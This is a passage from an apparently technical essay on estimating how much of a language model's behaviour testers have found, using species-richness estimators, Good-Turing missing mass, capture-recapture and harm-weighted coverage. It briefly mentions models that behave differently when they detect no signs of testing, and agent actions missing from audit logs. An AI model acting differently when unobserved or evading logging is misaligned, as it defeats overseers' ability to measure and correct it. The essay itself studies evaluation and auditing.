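Schmitz and Rahmann (2025) give a simple derivation in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*. Suppose every behaviour appears λ times on average in a sample of this size, and the actual counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent rare events. The probabilities that a behaviour appears zero, one or two times are then e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ) ÷ 2. If f₀, f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of behaviours that appear zero, one and two times, then f₁ ÷ f₀ and 2 × f₂ ÷ f₁ should both be about λ. Setting the two ratios equal gives f₀ ≈ f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂).

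Real behaviours differ in frequency, which makes Chao1 a lower bound. The ratio f₁ ÷ f₀ is now the average λ of the unseen behaviours, and 2 × f₂ ÷ f₁ is the average λ of the singletons. Behaviours missing from a sample tend to be rarer than those that appear once, so the second average is higher. Chao1 uses the second average in place of the first, so it treats the unseen behaviours as more frequent than they are. Fewer behaviours would go unseen at that higher frequency, so the estimate of f₀ is too low.

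The formula fails when there are no doubletons, because it then divides by zero. A bias-corrected version avoids this:

estimated total = number observed + f₁ × (f₁ − 1) ÷ (2 × (f₂ + 1))

*Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) uses the same expression when f₂ is zero, and estimates coverage by dividing the number of behaviours found by the estimated total. The invented sample contains 119 behaviours, of which ten are singletons and none are doubletons. The estimated total is therefore 119 + 10 × 9 ÷ 2, or 164, and the estimated coverage is 73%. The true total is 1,109, so the true coverage is 10.7%.

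The estimate is so poor because the sample contains too few repeats. With ten singletons, the corrected formula cannot give more than 45 unseen behaviours, however many there are. A sample of 100,000 would typically contain about 90 of the rare behaviours once and five of them twice. The estimate would then be about 870, much closer to the truth. This improvement depends on the rare behaviours all being equally likely, which is the best case for Chao1.

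Schmitz and Rahmann tested Chao1 and many other estimators on simulated populations of 100,000 individuals and 10,000 species. Chao1 did well when the species were about equally common, but it greatly underestimated the total when many species were rare or when the sample contained only 1–5% of the population. For a model that handles a billion interactions a day, 10,000 interactions are 0.001% of one day's traffic.

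The lower bound also assumes that the singletons are real. In genetics, machine errors create sequences that look like new species and appear only once, and a careless judge of model outputs could do the same. If five mistaken labels brought the invented sample to 124 behaviours and 15 singletons, the estimated total would rise from 164 to 229. Biologists often delete singletons for this reason. Deleting them here would be worse, because it would leave the tester with 109 behaviours and an estimated coverage of 100%.

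### Why there is no upper limit

A lower bound on the total number of distinct behaviours gives only an upper bound on coverage. A safety decision would usually need a lower bound on coverage, which a sample cannot provide without further assumptions.

As the first section showed, replacing the thousand rare behaviours with 100,000 rarer ones would leave the tester's data looking the same. The data set no upper limit on the number of behaviours. Even a billion extra ones would almost certainly not appear in 10,000 interactions if their combined probability was one in a million. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) similarly points out that any sample could have come from a population in which every singleton (an item seen exactly once) was drawn from a reservoir where no two items are alike.

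Mao and Lindsay (2007), in *Estimating the number of classes*, proved more generally that if a method gives upper confidence limits that are reliable for every population, those limits must often be infinite. They quote the statistician I. J. Good, who thought there was nearly always a good chance of "a very large number of extremely rare species".

Mao and Lindsay's example from genetics shows how far estimates can diverge. In a sample of 2,586 gene fragments from 1,825 genes, 1,434 genes appeared once and 253 twice. Chao1 estimates about 5,900 genes in total. Mao and Lindsay show that Chao1 is the first in a series of rising lower bounds, each using more of the data, and the next gives about 7,400. Three older estimators give about 4,100, about 10,000 and a negative number. Higher bounds in the series are closer to the true total on average but vary more from sample to sample. *Better lower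 bounds for missing species* (2016) likewise concludes that finite data can always provide a finite lower bound but can never rule out an infinite number of species.

Böhme concedes that it is trivial to write a program with a branch that almost never runs, but replies that typical programs are not like that and that estimators from ecology have shown promise in tests on real software. This is a fair defence of using the estimators, though his own week-long fuzzing run eventually found more paths than an earlier estimate of the total. The equivalent evidence for language models would be discovery curves, which *The Architecture of Errors* lacks.

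A closed list sets an upper limit on the count. *Estimating the Richness of a Population* adapts Chao1 to an archaeological problem with at most 108 possible classes of artefact. Someone searching for Petrova and Burden's behaviours could similarly be sure that no more than 37 were left to find, but only because the list excludes any other behaviour.

Predictions about the near future are also possible. The classic method, from Good and Toulmin, adds and subtracts the numbers of behaviours seen once, twice, three times and so on. If r is the size of the next sample relative to the first, the expected number of new behaviours is:

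f₁ × r − f₂ × r² + f₃ × r³ − …

For 5,000 more interactions after the first 10,000, r is 0.5 and the formula gives 4.9 new behaviours, which matches the true average in the invented repertoire. Eriksson shows that the method is close to the best possible when the next sample is no larger than the first, but it becomes unusable for much larger ones. Other methods can predict for larger samples, but without an assumption about how the rare behaviours are distributed, their range grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. A tester can therefore predict fairly well how many new behaviours a short period of further testing will find, without knowing the total.

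### Comparing two lists

When a tester has run two searches, the overlap between their results gives another estimate. The method, *capture-recapture*, comes from counting animals. If a second search finds half of what the first one found, it has presumably found about half of everything. With n₁ behaviours on one list, n₂ on the other and m on both, the total is roughly n₁ × n₂ ÷ m. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives Chapman's version:

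estimated total = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

If two searches find 60 and 50 behaviours, with 30 in common, the estimated total is about 99. The searches have found 80 distinct behaviours between them, so estimated coverage is about 81%.

Software engineers have applied the method to inspections since the early 1990s, treating the defects that each inspector finds as one capture. They must decide which entries on the two lists are the same defect, which is again the problem of individuation. If a judge recognised only 20 of the 30 shared behaviours, the estimate would rise from 99 to 147. False entries also raise the estimate. If one list is complete and correct but a fifth of the other is false, the simple version of the estimate is 25% too high.

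The calculation also assumes that the searches are independent and that every behaviour is equally easy to find. Two samples of 10,000 interactions from the invented repertoire would each contain 119 behaviours. They would share the 109 common and uncommon ones, but usually none of the rare ones. Together they would contain 129 behaviours, and Chapman's formula would estimate a total of 130. Estimated coverage would therefore be 99%, while true coverage would be about 12%. The samples overlap so much because both find the easy behaviours. If the searches tended to find different kinds of behaviour, the overlap would be small and the estimated total could be too high.

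### Counting the actions that no log recorded

In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested capture-recapture where the true count was known. Theodoro used it to estimate how many actions AI agents had taken when some were missing from every log. An action was a tool call that changed something or sent data out. Counting these individual events is easier than counting kinds of behaviour because software can stamp each event with an identifier.

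The main experiment replayed recorded agent sessions. Two sets of logs recorded the actions, one where the agent sent its requests and one where they arrived. During each run, Theodoro shut down the relays that carried both sets and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later, so that both lost records at the same time. The final state of the system, including any messages sent, was a third source. The outage did not affect it, but it missed actions that the agent later undid or overwrote. On average, 6.8% of a run's actions were in no log or other record.

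The estimate treated the two sets of logs as one list and the final state as the other:

missing actions = (seen only in the logs × seen only in the final state) ÷ seen in both

Theodoro put a 95% interval around each estimate, and the interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, or 97%. The median error was about four actions, in runs of 316 to 353. The study planned 300 runs, but 23 broke its rules on timing or record-keeping, many of them while the laptop running the test was low on battery. If all 23 count as failures, the success rate is 269 of 300, too close to the study's 90% threshold to show that the method passed. Twenty of the 23 left full records, and scoring those the same way gives 288 of 300. The runs also drew repeatedly on the same 216 sessions, so they were not fully independent.

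Without the final state, the interval contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs. The same outage had removed records from both sets of logs, so their overlap was weak evidence of what both had missed.

Theodoro gives six conditions for trusting the estimate. Most of the failure rates below come from earlier experiments with simulated losses.

| Condition | How often the interval held the true count when the condition failed |
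|---|---|
| No trusted counter numbers every action | Not applicable: an auditor with such a counter can simply read it |
| The auditor can match records of the same action exactly | 89% and 40% in two environments, against about 95% with exact matching |
| At least two logs itemise every route an action can take, and neither loses a batch of actions all at once | 76% with an unlogged route; 34–61% when logs lost whole batches |
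| One source is of a different kind from the others | 4% |
| That source shows what the logs lost as often as it shows everything else | 19% when losses were a fifth higher for actions it could not see |
| The interval allows for losses in blocks | 56% |

These failures did not show up in the estimates. For example, when losses were a fifth higher for actions hidden from the final state, the intervals were barely wider than before. An auditor therefore has to check the conditions by examining how the logs work.

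A search for behaviours would struggle to meet several of these conditions. Behaviours have no identifiers, so matching them exactly requires first deciding how to divide them. A method that inspects the model's internals might serve as a different kind of source alongside traffic sampling and red-teaming, but it would have to find the behaviours that both of those missed as easily as the ones they caught. Behaviours that are very rare, or that the model shows only when it detects no signs of testing, may be hard to find with any of the three methods, and the estimated total would then be too low.

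## Weighting behaviours by how often they occur in deployment

Very rare behaviours make counting unreliable because each one adds as much to the total as a common one, but they hardly affect probability-weighted coverage. In the invented repertoire, the thousand rare behaviours make up 90% of the list but only one in a thousand interactions.

The *missing mass* is the total deployment probability of the behaviours that nobody has seen yet. When every interaction shows exactly one behaviour, all the probabilities add up to 1, so:

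probability-weighted coverage = 1 − missing mass

The missing mass is also the chance that the next interaction shows a new behaviour. Böhme calls it the discovery probability.

### The Good-Turing estimate

I. J. Good published the standard estimate of the missing mass in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. If f₁ is the number of singletons and n the number of interactions in the sample, then:

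estimated missing mass = f₁ ÷ n

The formula comes from comparing two averages. If a behaviour has deployment probability p, a sample of n independent interactions misses it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A missed behaviour adds p to the missing mass, so the expected missing mass is the sum of p × (1 − p)ⁿ over the whole repertoire.

A behaviour that appears in an interaction with probability p is a singleton if exactly one of the n interactions shows it, which has probability n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing this over the repertoire gives the expected number of singletons, and dividing by n gives the sum of p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. This differs from the expected missing mass only by a factor of 1 − p in each term, which is very close to 1 for rare behaviours.

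The second sum equals the expected missing mass of a sample with one fewer interaction, so the estimate is slightly too high on average. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives the known result that this excess is at most 1 ÷ n for any distribution.

The estimate also has an intuitive reading, which Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, calls leave-one-out. If we remove one interaction from the sample and its behaviour appears nowhere in the rest, that interaction would have been a discovery had it come last. If we repeat this for every interaction, the ones that would have been discoveries are exactly the singletons.

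The sample of 10,000 interactions from the invented repertoire contains ten singletons, so the estimated missing mass is 10 ÷ 10,000, or 0.001. The sample misses 990 behaviours, each with a probability of 0.000001, so the true missing mass is 0.00099. The Chao1 estimate of count-based coverage, based on the same ten singletons, is 73%, but the true figure is 10.7%.

Such a close match is partly luck. The number of singletons varies from sample to sample, and in more than 95% of samples it is between 4 and 17. That puts the estimated missing mass between 0.0004 and 0.0017, and the estimated coverage between 99.83% and 99.96%. Any estimate in this range is close enough for most purposes.

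### Why the mass is easier to estimate than the number

No single behaviour can add much to the expected missing mass. If it is common, the sample almost certainly contains it, and if it is very rare, its probability p is tiny. The contribution is largest when p is about 1 ÷ n, and even then it is only about 0.37 ÷ n, or 0.000037 for 10,000 interactions. An expected missing mass of 5% would therefore require more than 1,300 behaviours, and the sample would contain about 500 singletons on average, which would be hard for a tester to overlook.

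The billion extra behaviours imagined in the previous section would reduce count-based coverage to almost nothing. They would lower probability-weighted coverage by only 0.0001 percentage points, because their combined probability is one in a million.

Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, worked out how large the error of the Good-Turing estimate is. For large samples, the average squared error is approximately the average value of:

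(1 ÷ n) × [2 × f₂ ÷ n + (f₁ ÷ n) × (1 − f₁ ÷ n)]

Here f₂ is the number of doubletons, as before. The formula does not include the size of the repertoire, and a tester can estimate all of its terms from the sample. With ten singletons and no doubletons, the squared error is about 0.0000001, so a typical error is about 0.0003.

The average squared error of Good-Turing is at most about 0.62 ÷ n, whatever the distribution. For 10,000 interactions, that means a typical error of at most about 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points of coverage. Rajaraman and colleagues also show that no other method can guarantee an average squared error below about 0.25 ÷ n for every distribution. The worst-case typical error of Good-Turing is therefore at most about 1.6 times that of the best possible method.

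Labelling errors also matter less when behaviours are weighted by how often they occur. The five mistaken labels that greatly inflated the Chao1 estimate would lower the estimated coverage only from 99.9% to 99.85%.

### A bound for a single sample

A tester who has only one sample may want a limit that holds with a stated probability. Kalai and Vempala give one that applies to any distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the missing mass and f₁ ÷ n is no more than:

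1 ÷ n + 2.42 × √(ln(4 ÷ δ) ÷ n)

The proof combines three earlier results. The first limits how far the missing mass strays from its average, the second does the same for f₁ ÷ n, and the third limits the difference between the two averages to 1 ÷ n. Kalai and Vempala needed the bound to study why language models invent facts. They showed that, under certain assumptions, a model with well-calibrated probabilities must invent arbitrary facts at a rate close to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the same bound and adapts the estimate to data that include abstentions.

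For 10,000 interactions and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.0001 + 2.42 × √(4.38 ÷ 10,000), or about 0.051. The tester who estimated a missing mass of 0.001 can be 95% confident that the true missing mass is below 0.052, and that probability-weighted coverage is at least 94.8%. No comparable guarantee exists for coverage scored by count.

The margin is also wide, at about 50 times the estimate and about 50,000 times the probability of the catastrophic behaviour. It shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to 0.001 would take about 26 million interactions. Reducing it to one in a million would take about 26 trillion, which is 70 years of traffic at a billion interactions a day.

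The bound is loose partly because it uses the same margin for every distribution, however few singletons the sample contains. Statisticians have found tighter bounds that depend on the distribution, but these can be loose too. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) considers a population with d classes, where the typical missing mass is at most about 1 ÷ n over a wide range of sample sizes, while the best earlier bound is about √d ÷ n. With 1,000 classes, the earlier bound is about 32 times as high.

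An estimate of the missing mass, the total probability of unseen behaviours, can be close in absolute terms but far off in relative terms, and a better proof cannot change this. Suppose one model has no unseen behaviours and another has a single one with a probability of one in a million. About 99% of samples of 10,000 interactions from the second model would not contain that behaviour, and the estimate would be the same for both models. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator of the missing mass is consistent in relative terms for every distribution, so some assumption about the rare behaviours is necessary.

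The missing mass is also a total, so it does not give the rate of any single behaviour. Even a tester who knew that it was exactly 0.00099 could not tell whether it included the catastrophic behaviour. Without that behaviour, the total would be 0.000989.

### How the division into behaviours affects the mass

Splitting a behaviour lowers probability-weighted coverage when the parts are so narrow that the sample misses many of them. Suppose the tester divides each of the ten common behaviours into 10,000 equally likely variants, for instance by the subject of the document to be summarised. Each variant has a probability of 0.000009, and a sample of 10,000 interactions misses about 91% of them. Probability-weighted coverage falls from 99.9% to about 18%, even though the model and the sample have not changed.

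*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) reports this effect in data from wearable motion sensors. The paper measures how much of a system's deployment distribution has too few examples for the system to be reliable there. This measure, the blind-spot mass, is the total probability of all states with fewer than τ examples. When τ is 1, it is the ordinary missing mass.

The result depended heavily on how a state was defined. In a public dataset of 1,533 five-second recordings, counting each activity as one state gave 14 states. Dividing activities by the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and dividing them further by intensity of movement gave 78. The blind-spot mass rose each time. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability was in states with fewer than five examples. Pal and colleagues found the same figure in records of 275 hospital admissions, classified by diagnosis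 code, and take this as evidence that the problem is general. But almost any dataset will reach such a figure if the categories are narrow enough.

They recommend Good-Turing for states that have never appeared, but calculate their results from each state's share of the sample, which is zero for an unseen state. The 95% is therefore the share of collected examples that belong to states with one to four examples, and excludes the missing mass.

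A tester who thinks one sighting is too few can still sensibly require several. If a behaviour in the invented repertoire counts as found only after five sightings, the sample of 10,000 usually misses about three of the 99 uncommon behaviours and all of the rare ones, and coverage falls from 99.9% to 99.6%.

A tester could ask whether a new output is similar to an earlier one, instead of dividing outputs into fixed categories. Yi studied the probability that the next observation resembles something that appeared exactly k times in the sample. The leave-one-out estimate works here too. For k up to half the sample size n, its worst-case average squared error is of the order of √k ÷ n, the same as when only identical items match. The tester has to fix the similarity rule in advance. Because k must be at least 1, the result does not bound the probability of an output unlike anything in the sample.

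### Operational profiles

Software engineers adopted weighting by use long before language models existed. Its best-known advocate was John Musa of AT&T Bell Labs. In *The Operational Profile*, Musa (1996) traces the idea to a 1987 book he co-wrote. The idea was meant to make testing as realistic as possible, so that reliability measurements would reflect real use.

An *operational profile* is the complete set of a system's operations with the probability of each. StickyMinds' *More reliable software faster and cheaper* defines an operation as a major task that returns control to the system when complete. In an example from Musa (1999), the operations of a telephone service include processing a voice call that is answered without a pager (probability 0.18), the same kind of call unanswered (0.17) and a fax (0.15). A tester with time for 1,000 tests would run about 180 on the first operation,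 170 on the second and 150 on the third, so the most-used parts of the system would receive the most testing.

A language model's deployment distribution is the same idea applied to prompts. Writing it out as a table is impractical because users can type anything, so testers sample recorded conversations instead.

The best-known evidence that this weighting matters is a 1984 study by Edward Adams of IBM, which examined faults in nine large software systems over many years of use. *Software Metrics Programs* summarises the results, which were very consistent across the systems. About 34% of known faults each caused a failure less than once in 5,000 years of operation on average. Less than 2% caused failures frequently, meaning at least once in five years. Hatton (2001), in *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure*, likewise reports that around 2% of the faults caused most of the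 failures, and that a third practically never caused one.

Few datasets allow this calculation, because most fault records don't include how much people used the software. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, explains that Adams had this information because IBM charged its customers by machine usage.

A count-based score would treat a fault from the rare third as equal to one that causes a failure every few months. *Software Metrics Programs* also describes a large telecommunications system in which about 80% of the faults found before release were in modules that had no faults after release. The number of faults that testers find in a module can therefore be a poor guide to how often it will fail in use.

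However, a fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years on one machine will cause about two a year across 10,000 machines. Adams's figures measure only how often failures occur, so a fault in the rare third could still be the most harmful one in the system.

### What the sample is a sample of

The Good-Turing formula works for any source of independent observations. The missing mass it estimates is the chance that the next observation from that same source, whether users or a testing tool, shows something new.

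In Böhme's framework, the inputs come from a fuzzer. An earlier argument held that a fuzzer that finds no vulnerability gives no confidence that none exists, however long it runs. Böhme instead claims only that, if the analysis recognises each vulnerability as its own species and none has appeared, the chance that the next input exposes one cannot exceed the discovery probability. If a client required this chance to be below one in 100 million, the tester could estimate how much more fuzzing was needed. Böhme tested the estimators by fuzzing six programs for a total of 8.2 months, and they became more accurate as the number of inputs grew, even though the fuzzer did not sample at random.

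Such low figures are practical for a fuzzer. When Böhme wrote, Google's fuzzing service was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 projects. But the figures describe only the inputs that the fuzzer generates, so a bug it triggers once in a billion inputs might affect one user in ten or none at all.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the same formula to defects that users encounter. Each observation is a beta tester's encounter with a defect, and f₁ ÷ n estimates the chance that the next encounter involves a defect nobody has reported. They argue that a developer deciding whether to release software needs this figure more than the number of remaining defects. Ten defects reachable only through an obscure menu affect fewer people than one on the sign-in screen.

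The difference is just as large for language models. Suppose a red-teaming tool writes prompts that trigger only the thousand rare behaviours, each one time in a thousand. After 10,000 prompts, it would probably have found all of them, often with no singletons left, and the Good-Turing estimate of coverage would be at or near 100%. That is correct for the tool's prompts, but probability-weighted coverage would be only 0.1%, because those behaviours account for 0.1% of interactions in deployment. To estimate probability-weighted coverage with this formula, the tester needs interactions drawn from real use, or a good imitation such as OpenAI's replay of recent conversations. Even then, the result holds only while people use the model in the same way.

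The records also have to include repeated observations of the same behaviour. Public defect archives usually don't, because reporting a bug takes effort and most defects are reported only once, however many users encounter them. If every defect in an archive has one report, every defect is a singleton and the estimated missing mass is 100%. A list of red-teaming results with one entry per behaviour would produce the same meaningless estimate. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas recommend using automatic crash or beta-test data that record how many users each defect affects.

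The observations must also be independent, but use is often correlated. If one customer's script sends the same unusual prompt 50 times, a behaviour that would have been a singleton appears 50 times, so the estimated missing mass is too low.

### An upper bound that holds only on average

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas present f₁ ÷ n as a conservative upper bound on the missing mass because it overestimates that mass on average. Overestimating is the safer error for a release decision.

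A developer has only one sample, though, and the bound can easily fail in it. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas simulated a program with 20 equally common defects:

| Encounters sampled | Average estimate | Average true missing mass | Samples in which the estimate was high enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 89% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

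With 25 encounters, nearly half of developers would have underestimated the risk. The improvement further down the table is less reassuring than it looks. With 100 encounters, about 89% of samples contained all 20 defects, so the true missing mass was zero and no estimate could be too low. The other 11% lacked at least one defect, so their true missing mass was at least 5%. An estimate that high requires five singletons, and samples of this size contained an average of 0.6. The estimate was therefore too low in nearly every sample that had missed a defect.

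This simulation is a harsh test because each defect is so common. In the invented repertoire, where each unseen behaviour is very rare, the estimate from 10,000 interactions is at least as high as the true value in a little over half of samples, and usually not far below it in the rest.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge that the estimate is noisy and suggest adding a margin for sampling error. Kalai and Vempala's bound doesn't help with small samples. With 25 encounters and 95% confidence, its margin is about 1.05, which is more than the maximum possible probability of 1.

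Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas also consider defects that hide behind other defects. If a program crashes on the sign-in screen for some users, those users never reach the bugs in later screens. They compare the first defect to a closed door, and argue that the bugs behind it cannot affect more users than the first defect does. If the first defect has not been seen, it already counts towards the missing mass, so the bugs behind it add nothing to that total.

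The estimate works as a snapshot of the current software. But once a developer fixes a known defect that was blocking users, those users can reach parts of the software they couldn't before. If a sign-in crash affected 5% of users, up to 5% could now meet a new defect that the old estimate did not account for. The same could happen with an AI agent that always fails at the first step of a task. Nobody can observe how it handles the later steps until a developer fixes the first.

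### Does weighting by use predict reliability?

*An assessment of operational coverage* (Miranda and Bertolino, 2017) tests whether weighted coverage predicts failures better than unweighted coverage. It measures coverage of code rather than behaviours. Ordinary code coverage is the share of a program's branches, statements or functions that the tests have run, so it is count-based. *Operational coverage* gives more weight to the code that users run most.

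To calculate it, they rank the units by frequency of use and divide them into three equal groups. The high group gets a weight of 9, the medium group 3 and the low group 1:

operational coverage = (9 × share of high group run + 3 × share of medium group run + 1 × share of low group run) ÷ 13

In their example, a program has nine units, three in each group. The first test runs two low units, two medium ones and no high ones. Ordinary coverage is 4 ÷ 9, or 44.4%, but operational coverage is only 20.5%.

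These weights vary much less than real frequencies do, so the score is a compromise between counting and weighting by probability. For the invented repertoire, the same formula would give the sample of 10,000 interactions a score of about 21%, compared with 10.7% by count and 99.9% by probability.

The experiment used three common command-line programs: grep for searching text, gzip for compressing files, and sed for editing text. The researchers used versions with planted faults, 14 of which their tests could reveal. For each program, they generated 500 usage profiles by choosing operations and probabilities at random. They then drew tests according to each profile until ten in a row added no coverage, which took 57 tests on average.

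After every test, they calculated both kinds of coverage and the probability that the next test would not fail. They compared each kind of coverage with this probability using Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 1 when two measures put all cases in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The table shows averages over the three programs.

| Unit of code | Final coverage, ordinary | Final coverage, operational | Correlation with reliability, ordinary | Correlation with reliability, operational |
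|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branches | 31.3% | 87.0% | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Statements | 47.6% | 90.3% | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Functions | 64.4% | 95.3% | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Operational coverage had the higher correlation in eight of the nine combinations of program and unit. The exception was functions in grep, at 0.35 against 0.39. The gains are small even though the researchers used the same profile to weight the code and to calculate the chance of failure. The 87% figure is only a slightly better guide than the 31% figure to whether the program will fail, though it might make a tester far more confident.

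Miranda and Bertolino also used each score to choose tests. Choosing by operational coverage of branches left an average failure probability of 0.37%, compared with 0.98% for ordinary coverage. The figures for statements were 0.34% and 0.85%, and those for functions differed little. The two methods tied in more than half of the individual profiles, and ordinary coverage did better for branches in gzip. One possible reason is that a test aimed at rarely used code also runs a lot of commonly used code on the way.

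The researchers wrote the lists of operations from the programs' manuals, and random profiles may not resemble real use. They also note that other weights could give different results. For example, a tester looking for hidden faults in neglected code could give the low group the most weight.

Miranda and Bertolino's main warning concerns safety. They describe testing by operational profile as a good strategy "when safety is not an issue". Because the weights depend only on how often people use each part of a program, a rarely used part may receive too little testing and cause serious damage after a long time in operation. For software with safety-critical functions, they recommend considering additional tests that account for the consequences of failure.

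## Weighting behaviours by the harm they cause

Risk-weighted coverage weights behaviours by their expected harm. Other ways of including harm in a score can give very different results for the same search.

### Four ways to weight by harm

The simplest weight is severity alone. The score is the total severity of the behaviours found divided by that of the whole repertoire. In the invented repertoire, total severity is 99 × 1 + 999 × 10 + 1,000,000 = 1,010,089. The sample of 10,000 interactions contains the 99 uncommon behaviours and ten ordinary rare ones, with a combined severity of 199, so it scores 0.02%. This weight may suit a tester who expects attackers to seek out the worst behaviours, but it gives a catastrophe that occurs once in a trillion interactions the same weight as one that occurs once in a thousand.

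The weight used so far is expected harm, which is probability times severity. It gives the same sample a score of 8.9% and treats a thousand harms of severity 1 as equal to one harm of severity 1,000. That is reasonable for losses that add up, such as wasted money, but less so for a disaster that nobody can recover from.

For irreversible harm, a tester may care mainly about whether a catastrophe happens at all. They choose a severity that counts as catastrophic and add up the probabilities of all behaviours at or above it. If the total is q, the chance of at least one catastrophe over N interactions is:

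1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

In the invented repertoire, with the threshold at 1,000,000, q is one in a million. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1% over 10,000 interactions, 63% over a million and almost 100% over a billion.

A fix can look much less useful by this measure than by expected harm. If the model had a second catastrophic behaviour, equally severe but a thousand times rarer, fixing the more common one would remove 99.9% of the expected harm from catastrophes. But over a billion interactions, the chance of at least one catastrophe would fall only from almost 100% to 63%.

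*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the chance that harm exceeds a severity threshold when prompts come from a fixed reference distribution. It tested ten open-weight models and two frontier models for responses that consume excessive resources. The estimates varied substantially with the model and the prompt distribution.

The fourth option is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average harm in the worst fraction of outcomes. To calculate it for the worst 5%, the tester sorts all interactions by harm and averages the most harmful 5%. In the invented repertoire, these are the 0.1% of interactions with rare behaviours and a further 4.9% with uncommon ones. Their average harm is (1 + 0.00999 + 0.049) ÷ 0.05, or about 21 units, compared with 1.1 units for all interactions. The matching coverage score is the share of harm in that worst 5% that comes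 from behaviours the tester has already found.

The table compares the random sample with a search that finds only the catastrophic behaviour.

| What the score weights by | Random sample of 10,000 | Only the catastrophic behaviour found |
|---|---|---|
| Severity alone | 0.02% | 99% |
| Expected harm | 8.9% | 90% |
| Chance of severity 10 or more in one interaction | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of severity 1,000,000 or more in one interaction | 0% | 100% |
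| Harm in the worst 5% of interactions | 4.6% | 94% |
| Harm in the worst 0.1% of interactions | 0.01% | 99% |

The random sample has the best score only in the third row, where a threshold of 10 puts the catastrophe in the same class as 999 much smaller harms. The sample includes ten of those.

CVaR is already used for language models. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes training methods that improve a model's worst responses to each prompt instead of its average response. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) made CVaR their main measure of social harm, such as bias and misinformation. They gave 901 sensitive prompts to 11 models and averaged each model's scores on its worst 5% of prompts, about 45 prompts.

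Abhishek and colleagues argue that averages hide the worst failures. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a slightly higher average score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.46 against 0.45) but a lower CVaR (3.50 against 3.78). However, the other nine models in their results rank the same on both measures, so the average was already a good guide to which models had the worst tails on these prompts. They also say that their scores are meaningful only as rankings and do not measure real-world harm.

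A CVaR calculated from a sample can leave out the events it is supposed to capture. In a typical sample from the invented repertoire, the worst 500 of the 10,000 interactions consist of ten of severity 10 and 490 of severity 1. Their average severity is 1.18, but the true CVaR is about 21.

### The expected cost of failure

Software engineers have measured reliability by expected harm since at least the 1990s. Gutjahr (1995), in *Optimal test distributions for software failure cost estimation*, generalised earlier reliability measures by defining a program's unreliability as its expected failure cost in real use. For the invented repertoire, this is the total expected harm of 1.109 units per interaction, which is the denominator of risk-weighted coverage.

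A tester could estimate this cost by sampling real use and averaging the harm, but the costliest failures would seldom appear. Gutjahr instead used *importance sampling*, which tests some inputs more often than users submit them and then corrects for the difference. If users submit input x with probability p(x) and the tester chooses it with probability q(x), each test contributes:

cost × p(x) ÷ q(x)

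An input that the tester chooses a hundred times too often gets a hundredth of the weight. The estimate is therefore right on average for any choice of q, as long as every input that can cause harm has some chance of being selected.

Gutjahr also determined which test distribution gives the estimate the smallest variance. A short calculation shows what it looks like. The average contribution is the same for every q, so the variance is smallest when the average squared contribution is smallest. If m(x) is the mean squared cost of input x, that average is the sum of p(x)² × m(x) ÷ q(x) over all inputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum cannot be less than the square of the sum of p(x) × √m(x). It reaches that minimum when:

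q(x) is proportional to p(x) × √m(x)

The best plan is therefore to choose each input in proportion to its usage probability times its root mean square cost.

The square root matters for language models because the same query can produce different responses. If a query elicits a behaviour of severity s with probability r, and its other responses are harmless, its average harm is r × s but its root mean square harm is √r × s. If two queries are equally common, and one always causes a harm that the other causes once in 10,000 responses, the second should get a hundredth as many tests as the first, although its average harm is 10,000 times lower.

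Suppose only one type of query can trigger the catastrophic behaviour in the invented repertoire. It makes up one interaction in 10,000, and 1% of the responses to it are catastrophic. Its root mean square harm is 1,000,000 × √0.01, or 100,000, and multiplying by its usage probability gives 10. The same calculation for all other queries together gives about 0.45. The tester should therefore use about 96% of the tests on this one type of query. With 10,000 tests, the typical error in the estimate of expected harm would be about 0.1 units, compared with about 10 units for a random sample of real use.

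This is difficult because the tester must know in advance which queries are dangerous and roughly how often and how badly the model fails on them. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) derives an optimal distribution for choosing test queries and suggests applying it to coarse groups of inputs, since the full range can be large and complex. It leaves experiments on this to future work. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) describes a similar rule for choosing items from a fixed pool, in which the chance of testing an item is ideally proportional to the size of its loss. The rule omits usage probability because every item in the pool counts equally.

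Musa's operational profiles allocate tests by how often each operation is used. Musa and Williams (2014), in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, recommend also considering how critical each operation is. They advise running every operation at least once unless it is both very rare and non-critical. In the invented repertoire, this rule would let a tester skip the 999 ordinary rare behaviours but would require a test of the catastrophic one, if the tester knew it existed.

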